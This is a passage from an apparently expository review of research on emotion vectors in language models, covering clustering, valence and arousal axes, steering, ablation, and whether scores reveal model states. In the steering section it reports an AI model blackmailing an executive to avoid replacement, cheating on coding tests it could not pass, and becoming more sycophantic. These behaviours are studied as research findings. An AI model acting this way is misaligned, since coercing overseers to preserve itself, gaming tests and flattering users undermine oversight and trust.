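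However, the clustering program starts from randomly placed centres, and different starts can produce different clusters. Hollowell clustered the same Gemma vectors from 50 random starts and compared the results using the adjusted Rand index. The plain Rand index, *R*, is the proportion of word pairs on which two clusterings match, meaning that both put the words together or both keep them apart. With ten clusters, most pairs are apart, so even unrelated clusterings match on many of them. The adjusted index corrects for this with the formula (*R* − *E*)/(1 − *E*), where *E* is the *R* expected by chance for clusters of those sizes. It is 1 for identical clusterings and averages 0 for random ones.

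For example, suppose one run groups "angry", "hostile" and "scornful" together and "afraid", "nervous" and "ashamed" together. The next run moves "scornful" into the second group. The runs agree on 10 of the 15 pairs, so *R* is 0.67. *E* is 0.51, and the adjusted index is only 0.32, although five of the six words stayed in the same group. In a longer list, moving one word would lower the index much less.

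Hollowell's mean index across all pairs of runs was 0.686, and the lowest was 0.467. Every run used the same vectors, so this instability comes from the sorting alone, and a new set of stories might add more. Gemma's clusterings matched Claude's published clusters at 0.660 on average, almost as well as they matched one another. The two models may group emotions slightly differently, but the method is too unstable to detect such a small difference.

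Some groups were much steadier than others. Clusters for exuberant joy, anger and fear kept recurring. On average, 95 per cent of an anger word's ten nearest neighbours were in its own cluster, compared with 58 per cent for words for warm emotions such as compassion. The words that moved most included "infatuated", "paranoid", "embarrassed" and "bored". Cowen and Keltner also found dense groups with gradual edges in people's reports of their reactions to videos. This pattern fits poorly with the sharp boundaries that Ekman expects between emotions.

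### Stories by other authors

Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote all the stories for both of these studies. To find out whether the author matters, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, had two smaller models write stories and extracted vectors from each model using each set. The models were Apertus-8B, whose developers have published its training data, and Gemma-4-E4B, a newer and much smaller relative of the model that Hollowell studied. The table gives the highest correlation with human ratings at any layer:

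| Model and dimension | With stories by Apertus-8B | With stories by Gemma-4-E4B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apertus-8B, valence | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Gemma-4-E4B, valence | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Apertus-8B, arousal | 0.17 | 0.45 |
| Gemma-4-E4B, arousal | 0.21 | 0.41 |

The correlations for valence hardly depended on which model wrote the stories, but those for arousal did. Both models had higher arousal correlations with Gemma's stories, so the explanation isn't that each model handles its own writing best. Van der Ben and colleagues suspect that Gemma's stories vary more in intensity and contain more physical signs of excitement, but they did not test this. The valence correlations are also slightly inflated, because each is the best from 30 or 40 layers, while Claude's comes from a single layer chosen by its depth.

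The correlation with valence also changed differently across the layers of the two models. In Apertus-8B it was near zero for the first half of the layers and then rose sharply, while in Gemma-4-E4B it peaked before the middle and then faded. The direction that best captured valence changed as well. In Gemma-4-E4B, the valence directions of neighbouring layers had a similarity of at most about 0.55, even though the emotions kept roughly the same relations to one another throughout. Similarly, rotating a map changes where north points but keeps the distances between places. So when PC1 stops matching valence at some layer, the model may still represent valence along another direction.

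Random error may explain some of this turning, as van der Ben and colleagues acknowledge for Apertus-8B. They used nine stories per emotion, while Sofroniew and colleagues used 1,200. If the stories varied equally in both studies, the random error in each of van der Ben and colleagues' averages would be more than 11 times as large. Hollowell used 1,200 stories per emotion and found that the relations among emotions were almost identical from layer 27 to layer 34 of the larger Gemma model.

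### Comments written by people

The same contrast between valence and arousal appears with text written by people. In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) used Reddit comments that people had labelled with one of 27 emotions or as neutral. They subtracted the average for neutral comments rather than the average over all emotions. In Meta's Llama 3.1-8B, PC1 correlated with valence at up to 0.89, but no single component correlated with arousal above 0.54. This fits what Hollowell found with random sets of 27 emotions.

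Sun and colleagues then combined several components by regression, which raised the correlations to 0.97 for valence and 0.87 for arousal. They first fitted these axes to the model's own ratings of the emotion words, and fitting them to human ratings worked about as well. With only 27 emotions, though, a regression on several components can fit partly by chance, so a test on new material is more informative. When the researchers scored 44,728 single words along the two axes, the scores correlated with Mohammad's human ratings at most 0.71 for valence and 0.23 for arousal, explaining about 50 and 5 per cent of the variance. Arousal may depend more on context, which a single word doesn't provide.

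The 27 emotions also formed a rough circle on these axes, like Russell's circumplex. Sun and colleagues had chosen the axes to match ratings of valence and arousal, so we would expect some resemblance to a map of those ratings. The method did not guarantee a circle, though, because the ratings were of emotion words and the vectors came from comments. PC1's correlation with valence is better evidence that valence is prominent, because the analysis finds PC1 without using any ratings.

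### How much the settings matter

Small decisions about method can change the relations among emotions more than the choice of model does. In *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, Jeong (2026) used one procedure to extract vectors for 20 emotions and a neutral category from small models in six families. Jeong then calculated the similarity of all 210 pairs of categories in each model and compared these similarities between models. Among assistant models from five of the families, the rank correlations were between 0.74 and 0.92.

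The base version of the sixth family, Gemma-3 1B, correlated at only about 0.2 with every other model. Its activations pointed in almost the same direction even for unrelated sentences, which Jeong argues makes the comparison unreliable. The agreement therefore holds only for the five families whose activations were reasonably well spread.

Jeong also compared two sets of vectors from the same model, both recorded as the model wrote text, that differed in eight settings, including the number of samples, the layer, the token position and the baseline to subtract. The two sets showed almost no agreement, scoring 0.02 in one model and 0.03 in another. The comparison can't show which setting mattered most, and numerical precision may also have differed, because Jeong describes one of the two conditions inconsistently. Even so, the result is a good reason not to treat a disagreement between two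 studies as a difference between their models.

High agreement is also ambiguous, because any two models that place pleasant emotions near one another and far from unpleasant ones will have correlated tables, even if they arrange the unpleasant emotions differently. Comparing the tables for unpleasant emotions alone would show more clearly whether the models agree about anger, fear and guilt.

### Faces and scenes

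Some language models also process images, so researchers can compare very different kinds of stimulus. In *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026) extracted vectors for Ekman's six basic emotions from three such models, using three sets of stories, two collections of photographed faces, a set of artificial portraits and a set of artificial scenes. For images, they averaged over the positions that represent parts of the picture instead of over words.

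PC1 matched human valence fairly consistently across these sources, while the match between PC2 and arousal varied more. The first two components explained between 55 and 75 per cent of the variance. Six emotions allow only five components, so any two would explain 40 per cent even if the emotion vectors were unrelated, which makes these figures hard to compare with the 40 per cent found in the larger studies.

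The source of the stimuli affected the relations among emotions more than the model did. The median correlation between similarity tables was 0.95 when the researchers changed only the model, compared with 0.66 when they changed only the source. One photograph collection accounted for much of the difference. In most of the other sources, disgust was near anger and fear was near surprise, but with this collection's faces, disgust moved closer to happiness and fear closer to anger. Each table contains only 15 pairs, so a few such changes can lower the correlation considerably, but they matter here because they affect which emotions appear to be neighbours.

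Within a model, the text vector and image vector for the same emotion had a similarity of only 0.15 to 0.31. Xing and colleagues then calculated the rotation that best aligned the text and image vectors for five of the emotions and tested it on the sixth. For three of the four image sources, the similarity for the sixth emotion was between 0.29 and 0.53, and always higher than chance. The emotions are therefore related to one another in partly similar ways in both sets, even though the text and image vectors point in different directions. The text vectors could also steer how the models interpreted faces.

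### What the first two components leave out

Valence is the most dependable finding in these studies, but the vectors contain much more. PC1 and PC2 together account for only 40 per cent of the variance in Hollowell's data, and for almost the same share in Claude.

Random error probably explains little of that remainder. Sonnet 4.5 wrote separate stories for "afraid" and "scared", so chance features of one set should not recur in the other. If random error made up a tenth of each vector's squared length, two vectors with the same underlying direction would have a similarity of only about 0.9. The actual similarity is 0.987, so random error can account for little more than 1 per cent. Other vectors may be noisier, and the calculation doesn't rule out systematic habits in how Sonnet 4.5 writes about fear. Some of the remaining variance could reflect the settings and plots that the model associates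 with an emotion.

The participation ratio, (Σλ)²/Σλ², is one measure of how widely variance is spread, where each λ is the variance along one component. The ratio is 1 if a single component has all the variance, and *n* if *n* components share it equally. Hollowell's shares for the first three components imply a ratio between about 6 and 10. The emotion vectors therefore differ in several substantial ways, more than two but far fewer than the possible 170.

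Hollowell named dominance as a natural candidate for PC3, which is nearly as large as PC2, but did not test the idea. Reichman and colleagues had earlier found a component that resembled dominance in other models. Knowing whether PC3 corresponds to dominance would be useful because power is one of the things that separate anger from fear in people's judgements of emotion words.

The most direct evidence for finer distinctions comes from Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*. They gave models the same kind of labelled Reddit comments and asked for the emotion in each. They then trained a separate classifier on the model's activations for every pair of emotions. In Gemma-2-9B, which had enough data for 20 categories, the classifiers' average accuracy was above 90 per cent at every layer. In Mistral-7B, with 16 categories, it ranged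 from about 55 to 89 per cent depending on the layer.

Valence alone could not produce the Gemma result. If ten of the 20 categories were pleasant and ten unpleasant, classifiers that detected only valence would average about 76 per cent over the 190 pairs. The actual set also included neutral and ambiguous categories, but classifiers that perfectly separated three groups and detected nothing else would average at most 85 per cent.

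Choi and Weber also used the accuracies as distances, so two emotions were far apart if a classifier could easily separate them. When they plotted the emotions in two dimensions, the emotions formed a V, with neutral at the point and pleasant and unpleasant emotions along the arms, much as in human word norms. But the variance was spread over many dimensions. For Gemma's 20 categories, the participation ratio was about 17 out of a maximum of 19.

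That ratio exaggerates how many separate dimensions the model uses. Accuracy cannot exceed 100 per cent, so once classifiers can easily separate most pairs, those pairs all count as about equally far apart. Twenty points at equal distances from one another have a participation ratio of exactly 19, whatever the original activations looked like. Fear might be much closer to anger than to joy in those activations, but if classifiers separate both pairs almost perfectly, the measured distances will be nearly equal.

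The high accuracies were also measured on selected comments. Choi and Weber trained and tested the pairwise classifiers only on comments that the model had labelled correctly, about 19 per cent of the total for Gemma. The comments it had labelled wrongly tended to lie closer to the dividing line between the right emotion and the one the model had chosen. Leaving them out may therefore account for much of the apparent gap between emotions.

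## Whether specific emotion vectors do more than valence

A model's activations might differ widely between anger and fear without affecting what the model writes. A classifier can use any regularity in the activations, including one that the later layers don't use. To find out whether a direction affects the output, researchers have to change the activations along that direction and see what happens to the output.

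Steering adds a chosen vector to the activations, and ablation removes their component along a chosen direction. If *h* is a list of activations and *u* is a direction of length 1, steering replaces *h* with *h* + *s*·*u*, where *s* sets the strength. Ablation replaces *h* with *h* − (*h* · *u*)*u*, so every text then scores zero along *u*. For example, if *h* is (3, 5) and *u* is (1, 0), steering with *s* = 2 gives (5, 5) and ablation gives (0, 5). Steering tests whether later layers respond to a direction, while ablation tests whether the model normally relies on it. Both can mislead, because strong steering can produce activations that no ordinary text would, and ablation may have little effect if the model holds the same information elsewhere.

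Adding the "hostile" emotion vector also adds negative valence, which is part of the vector. If the output changes, the valence alone may have caused the change.

### Preferences between activities

Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether emotion vectors affect the preferences that Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports. They wrote descriptions of 64 activities and asked the model to choose one activity from every pair, presented in both orders, for a total of 4,032 questions. From the answers they calculated Elo scores, a type of rating used in chess. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping someone defraud elderly people scored 583.

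They also measured how strongly each emotion vector was active while the model read each description. Activity on the "blissful" vector correlated with the Elo scores at 0.71, and activity on the "hostile" vector at −0.74. They then steered the model with 35 vectors whose correlations ranged from positive to negative, adding one at a time to the descriptions of half the activities, at half the average size of the activations. "Blissful" raised the steered activities by 212 Elo points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. Under the standard Elo formula, an activity that previously had even odds against a rival would win about 77 per cent of the time with "blissful" and 15 per cent with "hostile". Across the 35 vectors, the steering effect correlated at 0.85 with the vector's original correlation with preference.

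The vectors do influence the model's choices, but a model that used only valence could produce the same pattern. Suppose each emotion vector has length 1 and a similarity of *a* with the valence axis, and suppose the activations for different activities vary equally in all directions. If preference depends only on valence, a vector's correlation with preference will be *a*. Steering with that vector will move preference by *k* × *a*, where *k* is the same for every emotion because the rest of the vector has no effect. The 35 points would then lie on a straight line, with a correlation of 1. The actual correlation of 0.85 leaves about 28 per cent of the variance unexplained, which could come from noise or from something specific to each emotion.

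"Valence" also describes only loosely what the experiment varied. The most attractive activities tend to be kind and the least attractive tend to be crimes, so a direction for moral goodness would do about as well as one for pleasantness.

### Differences among negative emotions

Later experiments in the same work are harder to explain by valence. In one test, an AI assistant learns from company emails that it is about to be replaced and that the executive in charge has a secret it could use against him. Sofroniew and colleagues used an early version of Sonnet 4.5 because the final one too often recognised the scenario as a test. Without steering, the model blackmailed him 22 per cent of the time. Adding the "desperate" vector at a twentieth of the usual activation size raised the rate to 72 per cent, and subtracting it lowered the rate to zero. Adding the "calm" vector also lowered the rate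 to zero, while subtracting it raised the rate to 66 per cent.

Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that positive or negative valence alone is not enough to drive blackmail. Valence could explain the results for "desperate" and "calm", since desperation is unpleasant and calm is pleasant. But adding either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, and adding "desperate" increased it, although "sad" and "desperate" are both negative.

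Arousal might account for the difference, since desperation is more activated than sadness. Suppose the tendency to blackmail rises by 1 for each unit of unpleasantness and by 1.5 for each unit of arousal. With some invented but plausible scores, this rule gets four of the five emotions below right:

| Vector | Valence | Arousal | Predicted effect of adding it | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
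| Desperate | −0.8 | 0.7 | +1.85 | Adding it raised the rate |
| Calm | 0.7 | −0.7 | −1.75 | Adding it lowered the rate |
| Happy | 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.50 | Adding it lowered the rate |
| Sad | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.30 | Adding it lowered the rate |
| Nervous | −0.6 | 0.6 | +1.50 | Subtracting it raised the rate |

The exception is "nervous". Like "desperate", it is unpleasant and high in arousal, so subtracting it should have made blackmail rarer. Instead, blackmail became more common, and the model's reasoning became confident and showed few moral reservations. This fits the everyday idea that nervousness restrains people, which neither valence nor arousal captures.

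Adding a small amount of the "angry" vector raised the blackmail rate, but larger amounts lowered it, because the model revealed the secret to the whole company and so lost its leverage. Desperation and anger are both unpleasant, high-arousal emotions, but they led to different actions.

In a separate experiment, the model had to write code for tests it could not pass without cheating. Cheating rose from about 5 per cent with "desperate" strongly subtracted to about 70 per cent with it strongly added. On one task, adding "desperate" and subtracting "calm" each made the model cheat every time. Subtracting "calm" filled its reasoning with capital letters and outbursts, while adding "desperate" left no visible sign of emotion. Both interventions should shift the activations toward negative valence and higher arousal, so the difference in style probably comes from something else in the vectors.

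This is the best evidence so far that specific emotion vectors do more than valence, though it has weaknesses. Adding any large enough vector might disrupt a complicated plan like blackmail, which would explain why "happy" and "sad" both reduced it. Random vectors of the same size would test this, but the main text reports none for these experiments. The descriptions of confidence, rage and outbursts also come from reading selected transcripts.

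Sycophancy and harshness, by contrast, followed valence closely. Adding the "happy", "loving" or "calm" vectors made Claude more inclined to agree with users' mistaken beliefs, while adding "desperate", "angry" or "afraid" made it harsher. Sun and colleagues likewise found that steering along only their valence and arousal axes could raise or lower both sycophancy and refusals in three other models. Broad dimensions may therefore be enough for some behaviours but not others.

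### Choices that follow hidden valence

If valence explains much of how emotion vectors affect behaviour, a vector for valence alone should affect it too. Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, built such a vector from short passages about eight states. They averaged the activations for contentment, absorption in a task, relief and serenity, and subtracted the average for distress, frustration, weariness and dread. They also removed the main components of activations on neutral text, much as Sofroniew and colleagues did.

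In each session, a model "visited" two zones with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2", six times each, and wrote a few sentences about every visit. Berg and Kaiser steered the model during visits to one of the zones, switched the steering off and asked which zone it would continue in. More positive steering made the model more likely to choose the steered zone. But it also made the descriptions of that zone more cheerful, and the model could have been responding to those words. When the researchers ran the same text through the model again without steering, the words alone still shifted the choice.

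They therefore ran a version with fixed text. The model wrote every passage without steering, and the researchers then put the finished text through it again, adding the valence vector only during the turns about one zone. The words were the same in every condition, so the only difference was in the model's cache, which stores the results of processing earlier tokens for use in later ones. They measured the choice as the log-probability of the steered zone's name minus that of the other zone's name, and compared this margin with and without steering. In OLMo-2-32B, the model they studied most, the margin rose steadily as they added more positive valence, while random vectors of the same size had effects near zero.

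Five of the seven models Berg and Kaiser tested showed a robust effect of this kind, but Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B did not. They also asked which zone the model would rather avoid. When they combined the two sets of answers, valence had a larger effect than any of 24 random directions in all seven models. But in Qwen3-32B the effect came entirely from the "avoid" question, and in Gemma-3-27B it shrank at the strongest doses, so the combined result does not make up for the lack of a robust effect in those two models.

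Random directions are a weak control because they may not represent anything in the model. Berg and Kaiser therefore built vectors for indoor versus outdoor, large versus small, and fast versus slow, all almost at right angles to valence. In the five models with a robust effect, steering with these vectors changed the choice less than steering with valence did. Most of the models could still repeat the passages accurately after steering, so it probably had not just damaged their representation of the text.

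However, the vector may contain some arousal, because distress, frustration and dread are tense, while contentment, relief and serenity are fairly calm. Berg and Kaiser acknowledge that they treated valence as a single quantity and did not compare specific emotions. Their experiment shows that something close to valence can guide a choice, but not whether dread and frustration would guide it differently.

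Another experiment tested whether it mattered who visited the zones. Berg and Kaiser rewrote the passages to describe visits by a woman called Maya and steered the model while it processed them. In all three models, this shifted the model's own choice 0.99 to 1.08 times as much as steering during its own visits did. When both sets of visits appeared in the same conversation, Maya's had somewhat more influence on her choice, and the model's on its own. But steering also changed the model's predictions about Sam, who had never been to either zone, at least as much as it changed the model's own choice. The vector therefore seems mainly to alter what Russell calls affective quality, in this case how good or bad the zone is for anyone.

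The effect of valence on choice depends on training. Berg and Kaiser compared four stages of OLMo-2-32B and found that hidden valence had little influence on choice in the base model. Most of the influence appeared during direct preference optimisation, a stage in which the model learns from pairs of answers, one marked as better. The valence direction hardly changed between stages. So a base model such as Hollowell's Gemma can have a clear valence axis that has little influence on its choices.

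In a final experiment, OLMo-2-32B had access to a tool that cancelled an unexplained "adjustment" to its activations. It used the tool on about 35 per cent of turns under strong negative steering, compared with 4 to 5 per cent under positive steering and about 7 per cent under random steering. This is further evidence that valence affects behaviour. However, the steering also changed what the model wrote, and the experiment did not separate the effects of that text from those of the hidden activations.

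### An axis learned from rewards

Berg and Kaiser still started from passages about feelings. Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, found a similar axis without using any emotional text. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards some actions and punishes others, to train several models to navigate a maze whose symbols had no obvious emotional meaning. They computed one vector from moves that led to reward and another from moves that led to punishment.

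The reward and punishment vectors pointed in nearly opposite directions, and the punishment vector aligned with vectors for negative emotions. On tasks unrelated to the maze, steering with the punishment vector made models describe themselves more negatively, express more uncertainty, refuse more often and abandon lines of reasoning too often. Steering with the reward vector had the opposite effects. Both vectors also had these effects in models that had never been trained on the maze, so Han and colleagues conclude that the training used an existing axis. They call this axis functional welfare, a measure of how well or badly things are going for the model, given what it is trying to achieve. They do not claim that the models experience anything.

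This makes it less likely that the valence axis is only a by-product of how Claude writes emotional stories. The punishment vector made words about failure and impossibility more likely, which suggests that the axis measures something closer to success and failure than to pleasure and displeasure. Failure and displeasure usually go together, but grief is very unpleasant and need not involve failing at a task. If the axis measures success, it should align more closely with frustration than with grief. Most of the results would also be the same whether or not the model distinguished frustration from grief for other purposes.

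### How a model reads a face

Xing and colleagues make the clearest claim of specificity. They steered three models that process both images and text. While a model processed a photograph of a face, they added one of six emotion vectors at the positions that represent the image and measured the change in each emotion word's probability. In Qwen3-VL, with one of the two photograph collections, the log-probability of the matching word rose by an average of 4.96, which multiplies its probability by about 140. The log-probabilities of the other five words fell by an average of 1.43. Random vectors of the same size changed either figure by at most about 0.3. The other two models showed the same pattern more weakly.

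In one collection of photographs, steering changed the model's answer about the person's emotion for 47 per cent of the images, but its answer about the person's gender for only 2 per cent. Steering therefore did not simply disrupt the model's perception of the image.

But the outcome here is itself an emotion word. Xing and colleagues found that the vectors tend to favour words for their own emotions when fed directly into the model's output stage, so the "fear" vector might make the model output "fear" without changing how it interprets the face. The vectors also didn't always change the answer. In a test on 3,500 photographs, steering with "disgust" made the model answer "disgust" less than 1 per cent of the time, while steering with the other emotions produced their own labels 14 to 60 per cent of the time.

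Averaging the other five words also hides the most important comparison, which is with words of the same valence. If someone steers with "anger", an average fall of 1.43 could mean that all five other words fell by that amount, or that "fear", "sadness" and "disgust" each rose by 1 while "happiness" and "surprise" each fell by about 5.1. In the second case, the vector would push the model towards negative emotions in general, with an extra push towards "anger".

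A further test avoided emotion words. Xing and colleagues asked Qwen3-VL to choose between "safe" and "dangerous" and measured how each vector changed the log-odds of "safe":

| Vector added | First photograph collection | Second photograph collection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anger | −2.60 | −1.42 |
| Fear | −1.98 | −1.13 |
| Disgust | +0.18 | −0.31 |
| Sadness | +0.52 | −0.30 |
| Surprise | +0.83 | +0.51 |
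| Happiness | +0.77 | +0.59 |

The "anger" and "fear" vectors pushed the answer strongly towards "dangerous", while "disgust" and "sadness" had small effects that changed sign between the collections. All four emotions are unpleasant, so valence probably doesn't explain the difference unless the "anger" and "fear" vectors have a much larger valence component. Arousal could explain why anger differs from sadness, but surprise is also high in arousal and moved the answer towards "safe". The result is good evidence that the vectors affect the answer through more than valence. It doesn't separate anger from fear, though, perhaps because angry and frightened faces can both be signs of danger.

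Choi and Weber also steered a model with emotion directions, but they mainly tested whether human readers found its sentences more positive or negative. That measure cannot distinguish one negative emotion from another, however specific the vectors are.

### Removing emotion directions

Xing and colleagues also ablated everything that distinguishes the six vectors from one another, which lowered Qwen3-VL's accuracy at recognising emotions from 99 to 81 per cent on one collection and from 99 to 78 per cent on the other. Removing the same number of random directions left accuracy at about 99 per cent. So the model normally uses these directions, but it must also have other information, because it still got about four out of five faces right without them.

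Comparing ablation with the removal of random directions can make it look more damaging than it is, because random directions usually carry less of a model's activity. Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, measured both in two small Qwen2.5 models. They computed directions for eight emotions from labelled Reddit comments and removed them while the models classified tweets as positive or negative. Accuracy fell by 9.3 percentage points in the smaller model and 9.7 in the larger one, while removing random directions lowered it by less than 1 point in each. But the emotion directions accounted for 4.7 and 8.1 per cent of the activations' squared size, and the random ones for 0.8 and 0.35 per cent.

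Khan and colleagues then weakened the emotion ablation until it changed the activations as much as the random ablation did. The extra loss of accuracy shrank to 2.39 and 1.10 percentage points, or about 14 and 7 of the 600 tweets. Both effects were still statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, though only just in the larger model. On 600 sentences from film reviews, the extra losses were 0.66 and 0.57 points, and neither was significant after the correction.

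These modest effects may have nothing to do with specific emotions. The task was to tell positive tweets from negative ones, and the emotion directions accounted for more than half the squared length of a sentiment direction computed separately for the tweets. Khan and colleagues say that their results do not establish a uniquely emotional mechanism. Removing only the valence part of the emotion directions in one condition, and only the rest in another, would have shown which part the models needed.

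### Taking valence out of a vector

The same idea gives a direct test of whether an emotion vector does more than valence. Let *v* be the emotion vector and *u* the valence axis with length 1. The part of *v* that contains no valence is

*r* = *v* − (*v* · *u*)*u*

Researchers would steer with *r* and compare the result with the effects of other emotions that are equally unpleasant and equally arousing. They would also need to scale *r* up to the length of *v*, since a shorter vector has a weaker effect whatever its direction.

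Suppose the "afraid" vector is (−4, 3) and the "angry" vector is (−4, −3). The first number is valence, and the second is some trait that separates fear from anger. Arousal is the same for both, so we can leave it out. Both vectors have a length of 5. Imagine two models, one in which a behaviour increases by 1 for each unit of negative valence and depends on nothing else, and another in which it also increases by 0.5 for each unit of the second trait:

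| Vector added | Effect if only valence matters | Effect if both matter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Afraid, complete: (−4, 3) | 4 | 5.5 |
| Angry, complete: (−4, −3) | 4 | 2.5 |
| Valence part of either: (−4, 0) | 4 | 4 |
| Afraid without valence, restored to length 5: (0, 5) | 0 | 2.5 |
| Angry without valence, restored to length 5: (0, −5) | 0 | −2.5 |

A researcher who steered only with "afraid" could not tell the two models apart, because both would show a large effect. Comparing "afraid" with "angry" reveals the difference. Removing valence makes it clearer, because the two effects then either vanish or take opposite signs, depending on the model.

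The test works only if the researcher has the right valence axis. Suppose the estimated axis is 20 degrees off, at (0.94, 0.34) instead of (1, 0). After removal and stretching, "afraid" becomes about (−1.7, 4.7) and "angry" becomes (1.7, −4.7). In the model where only valence matters, steering with them gives effects of +1.7 and −1.7. These effects come entirely from leftover valence, but they look just like a specific difference between fear and anger.

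The error may be larger than 20 degrees. In Khan and colleagues' smaller model, the emotion-based valence direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.08 with the sentiment direction for tweets. Removing components found in neutral text raised the similarity to 0.72, which is still an angle of about 44 degrees. Van der Ben and colleagues also found that the best valence direction can change from layer to layer. A careful test would therefore remove several estimates of valence at every layer where steering takes place, and check that human readers find the steered text no more negative than unsteered text. Even then, later layers might reconstruct fear's negative valence from the other information in the vector.

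None of these studies reports the full test among its main results. Sofroniew and colleagues compared how negative emotions affect behaviour other than the use of emotion words, but did not remove valence or match the emotions for arousal. Xing and colleagues did much the same with "safe" and "dangerous". Khan and colleagues matched the size of their interventions but removed valence together with everything else. Berg and Kaiser isolated something close to valence but did not test what was left.

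A good outcome to measure would be one that anger and fear should affect differently. For instance, researchers could have a model continue the story about the woman whose manager criticised her work, and record whether she confronts him or avoids him. If the "angry" vector with valence removed made confrontation more common, and the "afraid" vector with valence removed made it rarer, at several strengths and in many stories, valence could not explain the difference.

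## Whether a labelled vector reveals a state of the model

Suppose the "afraid" vector passed that test and affected a model's writing in ways that valence could not explain. A developer who then saw a high score for "afraid" while the model was answering a question might conclude that the model was in a state of fear. That conclusion depends on four premises:

1. The score tracks fear, and not something that merely accompanied fear in the stories used to compute the vector.
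2. The fear belongs to the character the model is playing, usually an AI assistant, and not to the user or someone in the text.
3. The fear lasts, as a state does, instead of appearing for a few words.
4. It is fear, and not a neighbouring emotion or negativity in general.

The conclusion is less secure than any one of the four claims it depends on. If each claim had an 80 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true would be 41 per cent. Even if they are all true, the state might fail the earlier tests for a discrete state, such as having a boundary.

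### Whether the score tracks fear

Hollowell ran the 171 Gemma vectors over 47,274 public documents and chatbot conversations, about 25 million tokens, and found where each vector scored highest. For 52.6 per cent of the vectors, the top token was a number, a punctuation mark, a blank space or a function word such as "the". A patent for a combustion engine was among the highest-scoring passages for both "desperate" and "surprised".

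This is partly how extreme scores behave in general. When Hollowell put 200 random directions through the same procedure, they peaked on such tokens 66.0 per cent of the time, compared with 51.5 per cent for the emotion vectors. Many of the numbers come from placeholders such as "NAME_1", which replace people's names in one collection of conversations. The digit in a placeholder was the peak for 36 vectors. Their emotions, such as embarrassment and gratitude, all concern how one person sees or relates to another, so names are likely to appear where these emotions occur. Language models may gather information about a passage at names and punctuation marks, as earlier research found for sentiment, or the placeholders may produce odd activations.

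Hollowell also checked 148 high-scoring documents that contained the vector's own emotion word. The highest score fell on that word in nine of them, or 6.1 per cent. That rate is low but well above chance. The high-scoring documents average more than 1,000 tokens, so if the word appears once, a token picked at random would match it about one time in a thousand. The stories used to build the vectors also avoided the emotion word, so nothing in the method favoured it.

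Taken as a whole, the passages usually fit the label, with raised scores across their emotional parts. So a high score on a single token is poor evidence that a text involves fear, much weaker than a high score over a whole passage.

Sofroniew and colleagues found that the scores can change with a message's meaning even when its wording hardly changes. In one test, a user writes that they feel great after taking some Tylenol and asks for help getting more. Changing one digit of the dose, from 1,000 milligrams to a dangerous 8,000, raised the "terrified" score in the later layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

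*AIPsy-Affect* (Keeman, 2026) controls for emotional vocabulary more systematically. It contains 192 short passages that convey one of eight emotions without naming it, each matched with a neutral version. In one passage, a father discovers that his brother has emptied his daughter's college fund. In the neutral version, the fund has grown and the brother has co-signed the account. An ordinary emotion classifier recognised the emotional passages as emotional, but it identified the intended emotion in only 5.2 per cent of them, compared with 82.5 per cent of passages that used emotion words.

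Language models' activations contain more information than that classifier's answers do. Keeman earlier tested six models on a smaller set of 96 such passages. Classifiers trained on the models' activations separated emotional from neutral passages perfectly, and were only 1 to 7 per cent less accurate at telling the eight emotions apart than they were with passages that used emotion words. The activations therefore reflect more than the presence of words like "furious".

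Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, proposes that a vector such as "desperate" tracks a kind of situation, in this case one with few options left. Writers usually describe people in such situations as desperate, so the situation and the emotion occur together in the training text. Keeman's passages cannot be used to separate the two, because they convey the emotion entirely through the situation, so Keeman's results may still reflect recognition of situations.

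Part of Peiris's evidence comes from the system card (the developer's published report on a model's tests) for Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model. When the model tried to prove something unprovable, its "desperate" score rose. The score fell when the model settled on a trivial trick and rose briefly when it doubted the trick. "Hopeful" and "satisfied" then replaced "desperate" as the model presented an incorrect proof. Peiris considers satisfaction with a wrong proof anomalous if the vectors track something that works like emotion. But the episode fits both explanations, because people's satisfaction depends on what they believe they have achieved, and they are often satisfied with wrong proofs.

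The two explanations also overlap more than Peiris suggests. Many psychologists count a person's appraisal of the situation as part of an emotion, so a vector for "a threat that someone can do little about" would capture much of what "fear" means. The situational explanation is a stronger objection to inferring a state of the model from a score. In the Tylenol message, the "terrified" score rises although the only person in the text feels wonderful.

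### Whose fear it is

To separate the user's emotion from the assistant's, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight messages for which a suitable reply would have a different emotional tone. In one, a user complains that the last answer was useless. They measured the emotion vectors at the end of the user's message and at the colon after the word "Assistant", just before the reply begins. The two sets of scores were almost unrelated (*r* = 0.11). Scores at the colon also predicted scores during the reply better (0.87) than scores at the end of the message did (0.59).

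So a developer who reads the score at the colon is probably measuring more than the user's mood. But a score that predicts the emotional tone of a reply may reflect only the model's plan for that reply. The "loving" score rose at the colon for all eight messages, including the complaint, as we would expect if the model was preparing a kind reply whatever the user had written.

The researchers then computed new vectors from dialogues in which the two speakers had different emotions. They found one set of directions for the current speaker's emotion and another, almost at right angles to it, for the other speaker's. Neither set was specific to the assistant. The "present speaker" directions were nearly the same for the human and the assistant, and they changed little when the speakers were called "Person 1" and "Person 2". This fits the finding that steering a model during Maya's visits to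 a zone changed the model's own choice about as much as steering it during its own visits.

The blackmail scenario shows how emotion scores can mislead. The "desperate" score jumped when the model read an email in which the executive begged a colleague to keep his affair secret. It was high again when the assistant reasoned that it had seven minutes left to act. Someone who saw only the scores could not tell the executive's desperation from the assistant's. Knowing who is speaking at each token helps but is not enough, because an assistant can write about other people's feelings. In another conversation, the "afraid" score rose as the assistant considered whether a confused user might be ill, a response more naturally described as concern for the user.

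### Whether it lasts

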